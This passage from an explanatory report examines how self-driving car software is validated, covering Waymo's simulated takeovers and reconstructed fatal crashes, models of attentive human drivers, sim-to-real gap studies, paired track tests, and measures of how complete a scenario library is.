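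More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The study counted 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated, including any from 65,000 miles driven without an operator. None was expected to cause severe injuries, but eight were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle.

In four of the simulated collisions, the Waymo car was slowing to turn right when another driver tried to pass it on the right. On the road the operator took over, but in the simulation the software turned and the cars collided. In another, a car came towards the Waymo car on the wrong side of the road at night. The simulated Waymo car stopped, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. The team had assumed that a driver on the wrong side of the road was too impaired to react.

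The simulations had to be extremely accurate for the count of contacts to be right. In 27 cases contact occurred only in simulation, and these were fewer than one takeover in 1,000, so there were more than 27,000 takeovers. If the method had wrongly ruled out contact in just one takeover in 1,000, it would have missed about as many contacts as it found. But most takeovers had nothing to do with safety, so the model of human reactions rarely mattered.

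The driver model gave only one response to each situation, although real drivers vary. If an attentive driver would stop in time in each of 100 takeovers, but 5% of drivers would be distracted and crash, the expected number of crashes is five. A model of an attentive driver would predict none. Schwall and colleagues suggested assigning probabilities to the possible outcomes instead.

Even if every simulation was right, 6.1 million miles is too few to establish the rate of severe crashes. By the rule of three, driving that far without one is compatible with a true rate of up to 49 per 100 million miles, while human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. The results are also old, and Waymo's cars have now driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, which gives far more direct evidence about the present system.

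### Fatal crashes with a different driver

Engineers can also use crashes that no test car recorded, if they can reconstruct them. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) did this in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* for fatal crashes in Chandler, a city near Phoenix where Waymo was already running its service. An outside engineering firm used police reports, photographs, witness statements and any data recorders in the cars to work out how each vehicle had moved. The firm did not know that Waymo would use the reconstructions or what they were for.

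The study covered 72 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017. In each crash, Waymo's software replaced the driver who had made the first unexpected move, the driver who had to respond to it, or each of them in separate runs. This produced 91 simulations, 52 with the software in the first role and 39 with it in the second.

If Waymo's software simply replaced a speeding driver a few seconds before the crash, its car would travel more slowly and might reach the junction after the other car had gone. The team therefore worked out the path the Waymo car would take if the other car weren't there, and timed its approach so that the two would collide unless the Waymo car took action. The team then started the simulation early enough for the software to settle into normal driving before its simulated sensors could detect the other car.

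In the 52 simulations where Waymo's software replaced the driver who had started the encounter, it avoided every crash without hard braking or swerving. The software's design nearly guarantees this result, because the original drivers had done things it is designed not to do, such as running a red light or drifting out of their lane.

The 39 simulations in which the software had to respond were a harder test. The software prevented 32 of the crashes and made four less severe. In one of those four, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In the remaining three simulations, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, as it had hit the original car. Waymo (2021) reported that the software avoided or mitigated every crash that involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

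Some of the study's assumptions made the test harder than reality. The simulated other driver never braked or swerved, even if the real one had. Other assumptions may have made the test easier, because the reconstructions left out most of the surrounding traffic. In the real crash, a car may have been in a lane that was empty in the simulation, or a truck may have hidden the danger. The study also used only one reconstruction of each crash, although the evidence often allowed for several speeds and timings.

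The sample also included only crashes that the human drivers had failed to avoid, and police reports described many of those drivers as impaired. Doing better than they did does not show that the software is better than an ordinary sober driver.

### Comparison with an attentive human

To set a higher standard, Waymo (2022) introduced NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), a model of a driver who is sober and always watching the danger. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared this model with Waymo's software in the Chandler crashes. The study first appeared in 2022, so its results describe software from that time.

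NIEON's reaction time varies with the situation. It starts from what a driver would expect, such as a car at a side road waiting its turn, and reacts once enough evidence has built up that this expectation was wrong. A person has to mark when the evidence begins and when it becomes clear. The simulated driver then brakes, or brakes and swerves, as hard as people typically do in near misses. Full braking is 8.3 metres per second squared and takes about 0.3 seconds to build up. With that braking, the driver behind in the earlier example could take up to 2.2 seconds to react and still stop in time.

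The comparison used the 16 simulations in which the Waymo software had needed to brake hard or swerve.

| Outcome in 16 emergencies | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

Chance could easily produce a lead of two crashes out of 16. Waymo's lead on injuries is clearer, because its software left less than half as much injury risk as NIEON did. But Scanlon and colleagues started NIEON at the Waymo software's speed and position in each emergency, so the comparison covers only the last few seconds and leaves out whether a good human driver would have got into the emergency at all. NIEON is also a demanding standard, since nobody watches the road perfectly all the time.

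In June 2026, Waymo (2026) announced a successor to NIEON called ReD, for "Reference Driver". It does not need anyone to mark the evidence by hand, so Waymo could run it on thousands of scenarios. Unlike NIEON, it can also slow down early to avoid danger. Waymo says it uses ReD to assess its software, but the announcement includes no results comparing the two.

*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind ReD. The simulated driver generates many possible paths for another vehicle, giving more weight to those that obey traffic rules. It keeps its current plan until events have been surprising enough for long enough, then looks for a better one. It prefers plans that avoid a collision, keep a safe distance, stay in the lane, hold its speed and need little braking or steering.

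Schumann and colleagues tuned the model on two situations, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that drifts into the driver's lane. Without changing any settings, they then tested it on a third, in which a car turns right into the driver's path. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator.

The model also reproduced some human failures. When an oncoming car headed almost straight at the driver, most people in the driving simulator crashed because they could not tell which way it would go. The model crashed in 82% of its runs, and in 52% when the researchers let it consider ten times as many plans. Software that beats ReD in such a case drives better than a person with normal limits on fast thinking, which is a reasonable standard but well short of the best possible driving.

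ReD matches human drivers less closely in other respects. Its reactions vary less than people's, and in one version of the oncoming-car test it usually steered at least half a second too late. Each test had only one other vehicle, which didn't react to the driver. BMW and cogniBIT, another company, have similar models, but Schumann and colleagues found too little published detail to compare them usefully.

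### Checking each release against known trouble

Replay is most useful for checking whether an update has made the software better or worse. Waymo adds takeovers to a scenario library so that it can test later versions in the same situations. A developer can run a new version through thousands of past problems overnight, which no test fleet could do on the road.

Using the same encounters for both versions also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the old version fails 40 of 10,000 recorded encounters and the new one fails 30. If each had faced a different set of encounters, a difference of ten could easily be due to chance. But if they faced the same set and both failed in 25 of the same encounters, the new version fixed 15 failures and introduced five. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the new one would occur only about 2% of the time. Engineers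 can also study the five new failures.

Replay works best for small updates, because the updated car then stays close to the recorded path and the other drivers' recorded behaviour remains plausible. After a complete redesign, more of the result depends on the model of how people react.

Replaying recorded drives is less informative if developers have used the same recordings to improve the software. A new version may pass because engineers fixed those particular cases, yet still fail in similar ones. Schwall and colleagues avoided this by simulating the 2019 takeovers with the software that was driving at the time. They wrote that results from a newer version could be misleading because Waymo had already used those takeovers to improve it. Developers can keep some recordings back for a final check, but once they act on the results, those recordings become part of development too.

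### A thousand reruns of a million miles

Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles a week on the road and its simulated driving totals tens of billions of miles. Adding the two together, or applying the rule of three to the simulated miles, would be a mistake because reruns of the same mile are not independent.

Suppose a developer reruns a million recorded miles a thousand times. If the recordings contain three children running into the road, the simulation contains 3,000 such events, but they involve the same three children on the same three streets. A situation that occurs once in 10 million miles has about a 10% chance of being in the recordings, and if it isn't there, it will also be missing from the billion simulated miles.

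Statisticians can put a number on how much the reruns add. If a developer reruns each of *m* miles *k* times, and the results of any two reruns of the same mile have a correlation of *ρ*, the reruns are worth about

*mk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent miles. If every rerun gives the same result, *ρ* is 1 and the billion miles are worth the original million. If the developer varies how the simulated drivers react and *ρ* falls to 0.1, they are worth about 10 million. More reruns cannot raise the value above *m*/*ρ*. The developer also has to estimate *ρ* from the recordings, and the estimate will be too low if a rare but dangerous situation is missing from them.

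The variations are still useful for showing how often a particular encounter would end badly if the driver behind were slower to react or the child ran faster. Data from road driving is needed to show how often such encounters occur. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) therefore stated that neither simulation alone nor driving alone could give enough information for a confident decision to release a system.

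### What the choice of recordings leaves out

A million recorded miles are also a sample of particular places, seasons and times of day, and developers usually rerun only part of them. Takeovers are an obvious choice, but they mark only the dangers that an operator noticed. If a car passed too close to a cyclist whom neither the operator nor the software had seen, nothing in the log would flag that moment for review.

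Crash records have different gaps. Chandler had 107 fatal crashes in the ten years that Scanlon and colleagues studied, but only 72 were suitable for simulation. Of the rest, some lacked records, and others involved roads or vehicles too different from Waymo's. People also caused all of the crashes, so, like the PEGASUS recordings, the records leave out dangers that arise only when a machine is driving. Scanlon and colleagues add that an ADS might confuse human drivers and so cause new kinds of crash.

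The recordings also depend on how the old software drove. If it always waited for a large gap before turning left, the logs don't show how oncoming drivers respond when the car turns through a smaller one. A new version might often turn through smaller gaps, and the developer would have only a model's prediction of how those drivers would respond.

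## How is a simulator shown to match the road?

When new software does something that no recorded driver had to react to, its developer depends on a simulator to predict what would happen next. Engineers call the difference between a system's behaviour in simulation and its behaviour on the road the sim-to-real gap. Because of this gap, a car can pass simulated tests that it would fail on the road. It can also fail a test because of a flaw in the simulator, and engineers then look for a defect the car doesn't have.

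### Sensors, vehicle motion and other road users

A simulator has to reproduce what the car's sensors detect, how the car moves when the software steers or brakes, and how other people behave. Engineers check these against different kinds of data.

To check simulated sensors, testers usually run the same object detector on real recordings and on simulated copies of the same scenes, then compare how many pedestrians and vehicles it finds. They may also compare the images themselves, or the distances measured by lidar, a sensor that scans its surroundings with laser pulses. Images that look alike to a person can still affect driving software differently, as Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies.

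To check how well a simulator reproduces vehicle motion, engineers give a real vehicle and its simulated copy the same commands and compare how they move. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) did this with a small indoor car. The real car's left turns had an average radius of 1.79 metres, compared with 0.98 metres for the simulated car. Right turns matched much better, and the team suspected that the simulator's settings came from right turns.

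*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) found that the shape of the path carried over from the simulator to a real vehicle, but the simulated car's body barely leaned even when the car registered sharp sideways forces. A real car leans more the harder it corners, so the simulated suspension was probably too stiff.

The behavior of other road users is the hardest part of a simulator to check. Engineers can compare the speeds and gaps in simulated traffic with recordings, or compare crash rates, as the Michigan team did when tuning its simulated town. A close match is good evidence that the simulator is accurate in situations like those in the data, but weaker evidence of how people would respond to a car that drives unlike any that was recorded.

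Few published studies measure how simulator errors affect test results. Of the 235 in the review, 107 compared sensor data or object detection and 37 compared vehicle dynamics, but only eight reported how often the car passed its tests or the system disengaged. This is a serious omission because some errors reverse a test result while others don't affect it. Sharper simulated images might not change how the car drives, but a delay of 0.05 seconds at 15 metres per second moves the stopping point by 75 centimetres, which could turn a narrow pass into a collision.

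The accuracy a simulator needs depends on its use. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said a simulator good enough for testing planning could be unsuitable for testing perception. They found lighting, shadows and reflections especially difficult or costly to reproduce.

### A precise estimate of the wrong number

Simulated results can differ from those on the road because of mistakes in the simulator or in the assumed traffic. Running more simulations doesn't reduce this model error, and neither does importance sampling, which reduces only the random error that comes from using a limited number of runs.

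The one-in-a-million example assumed that the danger *X* follows an exponential distribution with a decay rate of 1 and that crashes begin at 13.8. Suppose that the true decay rate is 0.9, so dangerous encounters are somewhat more common than the engineers assumed. The true crash probability is then

e^(−0.9 × 13.8) = e^(−12.42),

or about four in a million. The engineers still simulate traffic with a rate of 1. After 1,850 runs they report one crash per million encounters with a standard error of 10%, and after 185,000 runs they report the same figure with a standard error of 1%. The estimate is four times too low in both cases, and the standard error gives no sign of it.

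An error in the simulated car can make the estimate just as wrong. If the simulated brakes are slightly better than the real ones, the real car might crash when *X* exceeds 12.42, rather than 13.8 as in the simulation, and the true probability would again be four in a million.

More traffic data would help the engineers estimate the decay rate. A 1% error in the rate changes the crash probability by about 14%, so they would need roughly 19,000 recorded encounters to keep the resulting error to 10%. Even then, the most dangerous recorded encounter would typically have an *X* of about 10, so the engineers would have to assume that the exponential curve continues to 13.8.

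Betschinske and colleagues similarly argue that methods that multiply real mileage by adding simulated events need as much validation as a complete simulation, because even minor inaccuracies can spread through the model and change the outcome significantly.

### The same scenario in simulation and on a track

The most direct check is a paired test, in which engineers run the same scenario with the same software in simulation and in the physical world. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes an early one at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The team built a detailed digital copy of part of the site and tested a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, an open-source driving system.

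In their scenario, the car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and walks on. The team varied when the pedestrian set off, the distance walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe, meaning the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The team chose two unsafe cases and five safe ones and ran each several times on the track with a dummy.

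Of the eight track runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation, five were unsafe, and in one of those the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of cases that were safe in simulation, 14 were safe. In the other, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. If the 15 runs were independent, one unsafe run would be compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to about 28%. The test is therefore much stronger evidence that simulation can find dangerous cases than that a simulated pass can be trusted.

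Some of the mismatch came from the track equipment, because an operator had to start the dummy by hand and its timing varied. To allow for this, the team measured what happened in four track runs and re-simulated each one five times. The simulated paths still differed from the real one by 0.9 to 1.4 metres on average, while repeated simulations differed from each other by only 0.2 to 0.4 metres. One possible reason was that the simulator did not properly model the effect of a slight uphill slope.

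Paired tests are also slow. Eight people spent half a day setting up this one scenario and another half-day on about 25 runs. Many later studies therefore use small vehicles, which are cheaper to run and do little harm when they crash.

The 2025 study of the small indoor car tested two driving systems, one that steered directly from camera images and one that used lidar to locate obstacles. The team used full simulation, real driving and mixed reality, in which the real car drove with virtual objects added to its camera or lidar data.

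| System and course | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality | Failures in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, easier course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera system, harder course | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar system, easier course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar system, harder course | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
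| Lidar system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Simulation underestimated performance in some tests and overestimated it in others. For the camera system, the mismatch came mainly from the simulated images, since the system failed all five runs of the harder course even when the real car did the driving and only the images were simulated. In the unfamiliar room, the simulator probably left out the background changes that confused the real camera.

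Lambertenghi and colleagues traced the lidar system's failures in the same way. When they gave the system the obstacles' exact positions, it completed all eight runs in both simulation and reality. A simulator that supplies perfect positions, as the Michigan team's did for Autoware, would have missed all four real failures.

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (October 2026) reports a larger comparison on a small robot, whose driving was deliberately disturbed in simulation and then on a physical track. Simulation caught 67% of the physical failures and missed the other 28. The paper's other scores imply that 58 of 61 simulated failures also happened on the real robot. A failure in simulation therefore reliably predicted a physical failure, but a pass in simulation was not reliable evidence that the robot would pass on the track.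 The physical track had a different shape, with tighter turns, so a better-matched simulation might have missed fewer failures.

Consumer safety ratings also use paired tests. Under Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), a manufacturer can submit simulated results for systems such as automatic emergency braking. Euro NCAP then picks cases at random and tests them physically. In each group of scenarios, at least 75% of these physical tests must match the simulation. The provisional limits for most frontal scenarios allow a difference of 0.2 seconds in when the car brakes and 1 metre per second in impact speed.

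Choosing the cases after the manufacturer has submitted its predictions is a good safeguard, because the manufacturer can't tune the simulator to those cases. But up to a quarter of the checks may fail, and the simulation may assume perfect perception. The physical tests would reveal a perception fault only if it affected one of the chosen cases.

Extending a match to nearby cases is also risky. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested eight open driving systems and found that most were inconsistent, in that a system could pass a difficult test and fail an easier one of the same kind. So showing that a simulator matches the road at gaps of 5 and 10 metres doesn't establish that it matches at 7.

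### Agreement between simulators

Since physical tests are expensive, some researchers compare simulators with each other. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as genuine only if it recurs in three simulators. This filters out many false failures caused by flaws in one simulator, but it could also discard a real failure that only the most accurate simulator reproduces, and it cannot catch a mistake that all three share.

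High overall agreement can be misleading too. In *SimFusion* (2026), most of the agreement between a simpler and a more detailed simulator was on scenarios that the car passed. They agreed on a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios, and they disagreed mainly on the safety-critical ones. If 20 of 1,000 test scenarios end in a real failure, a simulator that never produces a failure will be right 98% of the time. Developers should report missed failures and false alarms separately, as Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend in their 2026 review.

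A simulator can be wrong about absolute performance and still rank software versions correctly. *Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) tested six combinations of planning and control software in simulation and on a physical vehicle. The measured values were not directly comparable, so the study compared rankings. A reliable ranking helps a developer choose between versions, but it can't show whether the best one is safe enough.

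### Correcting simulated results with real ones

Paired tests can also help correct a simulator's results. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia, Harvard and Stanford, did this with control variates, a standard statistical method for improving a measurement that is hard to obtain by using an easier one that tends to rise and fall with it.

Suppose that in 100 paired drives the car's closest distance to another vehicle averages 9.5 metres in reality and 10 metres in simulation. In 10,000 further simulated drives the average is 10.4 metres. The 100 paired drives were apparently a little tighter than usual, so the engineers raise their real estimate by 0.4 metres, to 9.9. The simulator's constant error of half a metre cancels out. In general, the estimate is

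*F* + *β*(*G*₂ − *G*₁),

where *F* is the average real result, *G*₁ the average simulated result in the paired drives, and *G*₂ the average in the simulation-only drives. The engineers choose *β* according to how closely the real and simulated results vary together. In the example *β* is 1.

With *n* paired drives and *k* simulation-only drives, the best *β* multiplies the variance of the real-only estimate by

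1 − *ρ*² × *k*/(*k* + *n*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between real and simulated results. If simulation is so cheap that *k* is far larger than *n*, the factor becomes 1 − *ρ*². A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.19, so 190 real drives do the work of 1,000, a saving of about five times. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.75, which saves only a quarter of the real drives.

Luo and colleagues tried the method on real driving, using an Nvidia simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. At junctions, the correlation between real and simulated drives for the closest distance to another vehicle was 0.995. Combining 138 pairs of real and simulated drives with 781 simulation-only drives gave an estimate as precise as 807 real drives alone would have given. Despite the near-perfect correlation, this reduced the number of real drives needed only about sixfold, because the number of simulated drives was limited.

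In another of their tests, on a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07 and the simulator was almost useless. The team then trained a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the robot's target speed, which raised the correlation to 0.62.

The method helps much less with rare crashes. In the one-in-a-million example, a correlation of 0.9 would reduce the number of real encounters needed from 100 million to 19 million, which is still far too many to stage or wait for. For an event this rare, that correlation means, roughly, that the simulator reproduces 90% of the real crashes and that 90% of the crashes it simulates also happen in reality.

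Nobody could measure that correlation from a feasible number of pairs. In 10,000 paired encounters there is a 1% chance of seeing at least one real crash. Without one, the real results are all zero and show no relationship with the simulated ones. The formula then sets *β* to zero, so the simulated results have no effect on the estimate.

Engineers could use near misses instead of crashes, because near misses are common enough to appear in paired tests, but they would then have to assume that a simulator that is accurate for near misses is also accurate for crashes. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages and leaves out rare extremes. The method also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the driving in question, whereas developers tend to collect the interesting cases.

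The correction can also go out of date. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that it holds only for the control software and conditions under which engineers measured it. After each software update, the developer would have to check whether the old pairs still apply.

### Generated worlds

The simulators in these paired tests reproduce places and events that engineers can stage or have recorded. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, a simulator for events that its fleet has never encountered. It is a generative model that produces what the car's cameras and lidar would detect, and the scene changes as the car drives through it.

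Waymo built its simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Ordinary videos contain no lidar data, so Waymo trained the model further to turn what it had learned from them into the three-dimensional measurements that Waymo's lidar would produce. The model can therefore simulate how Waymo's sensors would record things it learned about from videos, such as floods or elephants.

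Engineers can control the simulation by changing how the Waymo car drives, by rearranging the road layout and other road users, or by describing the weather or an entire scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a lion, and a flooded street with floating furniture. The model can also convert a dashcam video into the camera and lidar data a Waymo car would have captured in the same scene.

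Generated worlds also help when engineers rerun recorded drives. A simulator that reconstructs a recorded scene has no data for areas the original cameras didn't record, so the image becomes distorted or incomplete if the car takes a very different route. A generative model can fill in the missing areas, but what it adds may be wrong, and when the image looks convincing, engineers have no sign of the error.

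Waymo describes the results as "hyper-realistic" and illustrates them with videos, but its announcement gives no accuracy figures. It does not compare generated lidar data with real measurements, or the car's behaviour in generated scenes with its behaviour on the road.

Waabi, a rival developer of self-driving vehicles, has published a figure for its own simulator, Waabi World. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, reports a "realism score" of 99.7%. Waabi recreates real drives in simulation, runs the same version of its software, and compares the two paths. The score is

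(1 − average relative distance) × 100.

Urtasun argues convincingly for comparing individual drives instead of overall statistics. A simulated truck and a real one might brake hard equally often, and the matching totals would hide that one brakes because it wrongly detects pedestrians in crowds and the other because it wrongly detects scraps of tyre on a motorway.

The score is harder to interpret, because the formula doesn't specify what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the length of the drive, a 0.3% discrepancy over 500 metres is 1.5 metres, which could be the difference between a near miss and a collision. An average can also hide a few bad mismatches. The five examples, which score between 99.0% and 99.8%, are lane changes, merges and a motorway exit, so they are poor evidence about emergencies. Urtasun overstates the result by calling it "irrefutable evidence" that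 the simulator faithfully reproduces real driving.

Other realism benchmarks measure the generated data directly. Eighteen studies in the 2026 review used scores such as the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of a set of generated images with those of a set of real ones. A generator could score well and still put one pedestrian at the wrong distance. The high correlations that Luo and colleagues found for Nvidia's simulator are more useful for a safety test because they concern how the car drove.

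### Checking an event that nobody has recorded

A simulated event with no real counterpart cannot be checked by a paired test. Waymo says that its model has learned broadly about the world from videos, and that scenes converted from real footage are the most realistic because they start from something that happened. Waabi's approach is to prove that its simulator is realistic across a comprehensive range of situations, then use it to replace much of the driving on real roads. Both companies ask the public to accept that a simulator that is accurate in recorded situations is also accurate in unrecorded ones.

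Developers could test that claim by withholding recordings of some rare events from the model. If Waymo had lidar recordings of a flooded street, for instance, it could leave them all out of the training data, have the model generate a similar flood, and compare the lidar data and the car's driving in the real and generated floods. Repeating this for many kinds of rare event would show how well the model handles events it was not trained on. Lambertenghi and colleagues also recommend keeping evaluation data separate from training data, and suggest testing whether generated camera and lidar data agree with each other and whether other road users react plausibly.

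Engineers may be able to physically reproduce parts of an event that has never been recorded. For example, they can measure how lidar reflects off standing water, or place a large animal-shaped dummy on a track. These tests check what the sensors would detect, but not how a frightened elephant would move or how drivers around it would react.

Simulated failures are easier to follow up than simulated passes. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that searches recorded data for scenes matching a simulated failure, so engineers can check whether the software also fails on real sensor data. If the car misjudges a generated flood, engineers could search for large puddles and wet roads. If it drives through the flood safely, they learn much less, because the generated water may have been easier to detect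 than real water.

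## When can a scenario library be called complete?

Even a perfect simulator tests a car only in the situations that engineers put into it. To describe how much of real traffic those situations include, developers use a coverage figure, which is the share of a defined set of situations that the tests have exercised. The figure therefore depends on how the set is defined. If an engineer's list of hazards has no entry for a mattress falling off a truck, the tests can cover 100% of the list without including that event. A scenario library can be complete only relative to some description of traffic, and at best only for events more common than a stated frequency.

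### Five measures of coverage

| Share of | What 100% means | What the tests can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| ODD attributes | Every listed condition, such as rain or a tunnel, appears in some test | Dangerous combinations, and conditions nobody listed |
| Combinations of attributes | Every listed pair or triple appears together in some test | Larger combinations, and exact timings and distances |
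| A parameter space | The tests reach every region of the chosen ranges | Values outside the ranges, and parameters nobody included |
| Recorded driving | Every recorded moment fits a known category | Unrecorded events, and differences within a broad category |
| Recorded crash types | Every type of crash in the records has a test | Dangers that people usually avoid or that only a machine would face |

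Single attributes are easy to cover, because one test in a tunnel and another with a motorcyclist cover both, even if no test puts a motorcyclist in a tunnel. Combinations are harder, because twenty yes-or-no attributes form only 190 pairs but more than a million full combinations. Parameter ranges, such as those in the PEGASUS scenarios, also multiply the number of combinations. Amersbach and Winner, in *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* (2019), conclude that everyone involved therefore has to agree on a criterion for how much coverage is enough.

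A measure from de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, counts how often each attribute, or tag, occurs with each category of scenario. If *N*(*L*, *C*) is the number of recorded scenarios in category *C* with tag *L*, the coverage is

(1 / (*n* × number of tags × number of categories)) × Σ min(*n*, *N*(*L*, *C*)),

where the sum runs over all pairings of a tag with a category. Each pairing counts for at most *n* scenarios, so thousands of examples of a common pairing cannot make up for a missing one.

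The team tried this on highD, a set of drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. The 10 categories and 18 tags gave 180 pairings, and each occurred at least 10 times, so coverage was 100% for *n* = 10. Coverage was lower for *n* = 100, since one pairing, in which a car changed lanes with a vehicle behind it while another vehicle moved to the right, occurred only 12 times. All the tags described vehicles and their movements, so the score did not reflect the range of weather or times of day in the recordings.

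De Gelder and colleagues also measured how much of the recordings their scenario categories covered, and found that the 10 categories covered about 75% of all moments. Adding an eleventh, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would have raised the figure to 100%. Using only two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also have achieved 100%.

Counting vehicles instead of moments showed that many vehicles alongside or behind the car were not main participants in any scenario, whereas every vehicle within 10 metres ahead in the same lane was. Only one of the 10 categories had a main participant that could stay behind the car throughout, even though a vehicle behind can hit it.

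Crash records show which situations have already hurt people. In 2018 NHTSA used them to draw up about 50 functional scenarios, according to *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), by DGITM, the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and transport. A library could include all of these scenarios and still leave out many near misses.

All five measures also depend on what counts as exercising a situation. Li and colleagues give the example of two cars approaching a merge at the same speed. If the danger zone extends 5 metres either side of the merge point, the cars can collide only if their distances from it differ by 10 metres or less. If the other car is placed at random, up to 100 metres closer to the merge point or farther from it than the test car, a test car that ignores the other car will pass about nine tests in ten. A coverage count should therefore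 include only cases in which the test car has to react.

A software update can also stop a case from testing what it was designed to test. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, describe a test in which a car moves into a gap between two others. One version of the software moves in too close to another car and fails. A more cautious version doesn't change lanes at all, so the case no longer tests lane changes. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that reusing recorded drives as tests is generally equivalent to random testing, and that engineers must derive new cases for each new system.

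### Saturation and the coupon collector

When a developer starts recording traffic, almost every trip adds a new category to the library, but new categories later become rare. This levelling off, called saturation, is usually offered as evidence that a library is nearly complete.

Hauer and colleagues made the argument precise with the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many random picture cards someone must buy to complete a set. Suppose there are *N* equally likely types and the collector has seen *k* of them. The next observation is new with probability (*N* − *k*)/*N*, so the average wait for a new type is *N*/(*N* − *k*). Adding up the waits gives

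*N* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*).

If 1,000 scenario types are equally likely, seeing all of them takes about 7,500 observations on average. The first 900 types take about 2,300 and the other 100 take about 5,200, including 1,000 for the last one alone. A library can therefore look nearly complete when most of the observations are still to be made.

Some types of traffic situation are rarer than others, and the rarest determines how long a library takes to complete. By the rule of three, it takes about 3/*p* observations to have a 95% chance of seeing a type with probability *p* at least once. A type that makes up one in 100,000 scenarios therefore takes about 300,000 observations, far more than it would take to see every one of 1,000 equally likely types.

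Hauer and colleagues turned this into a rule for when to stop collecting. To the known scenario types they add one imaginary undiscovered type with a chosen probability, then simulate how many observations it would take to see every type. If the developer already has more observations than that and has found no new type, collection can stop.

They tried the rule on four distributions of scenario types, three of them invented. With an imaginary type that makes up one in 1,000 scenarios, a motorway list of 15 types and one of 45 both needed about 3,000 observations for 95% certainty. A city list of 30 types needed 46,000 because half of its known types were rarer than the imaginary one. In another example, a developer had 50,000 observations, enough to be 99% sure of having seen any type that makes up at least one in 10,000 scenarios, since that takes about 46,600. Ruling out a type that makes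 up one in 100,000 would take about 513,000.

The rule considers only one undiscovered type at a time. If there were 100 undiscovered types of one in 10,000 each, 30,000 observations would miss about five of them on average, and it would take about 76,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing them all. (How often unseen types occur in total is a separate statistical question.)

The rule also works only if the observations are independent and come from the traffic the car will meet, but an hour in one traffic jam produces many similar scenarios. Hauer and colleagues warn that more driving in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. The library may therefore appear saturated only because the test fleet keeps driving the same roads.

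The distance needed to observe rare scenario types limits this argument. The highD recordings contained roughly six scenarios per kilometre, so a type that makes up one in 100,000 of them would occur about once every 17,000 km. A developer would need about 2 billion km to have a 95% chance of seeing a type as rare as fatal accidents on German motorways.

A library can still save a great deal of driving, because a type of situation is usually much more common than the deaths it causes. If a situation occurs every 100,000 km and the automated car would have a fatal crash in one of every 5,000 such encounters, it would cause one death per 500 million km. By the rule of three, it would take 1.5 billion km without a death to rule out a rate that high. But 300,000 km would probably be enough to record the situation once, after which engineers could simulate thousands of variations. They would have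 to recognise that the situation was worth testing and vary the right things.

### Finer and coarser categories

Suppose a library has 400 recorded cut-ins. If "cut-in" is a single category, coverage is 100%. If engineers divide it by vehicle (car, truck or motorcycle), light (day or night) and road surface (dry or wet), there are 12 categories, and the recordings might fall into only seven of them. Measured coverage would then drop to 58%, although neither the recordings nor the car had changed.

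Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues measured this effect on real data in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025). They cut the highD recordings into three-second pieces, each with up to nine vehicles, and trained a neural network to sort the pieces into categories. They then applied Hauer and colleagues' rule at 95% certainty.

| Number of categories | Observations needed, imaginary type of 1 in 1,000 | Observations needed, imaginary type of 1 in 100,000 |
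|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 301,999 |
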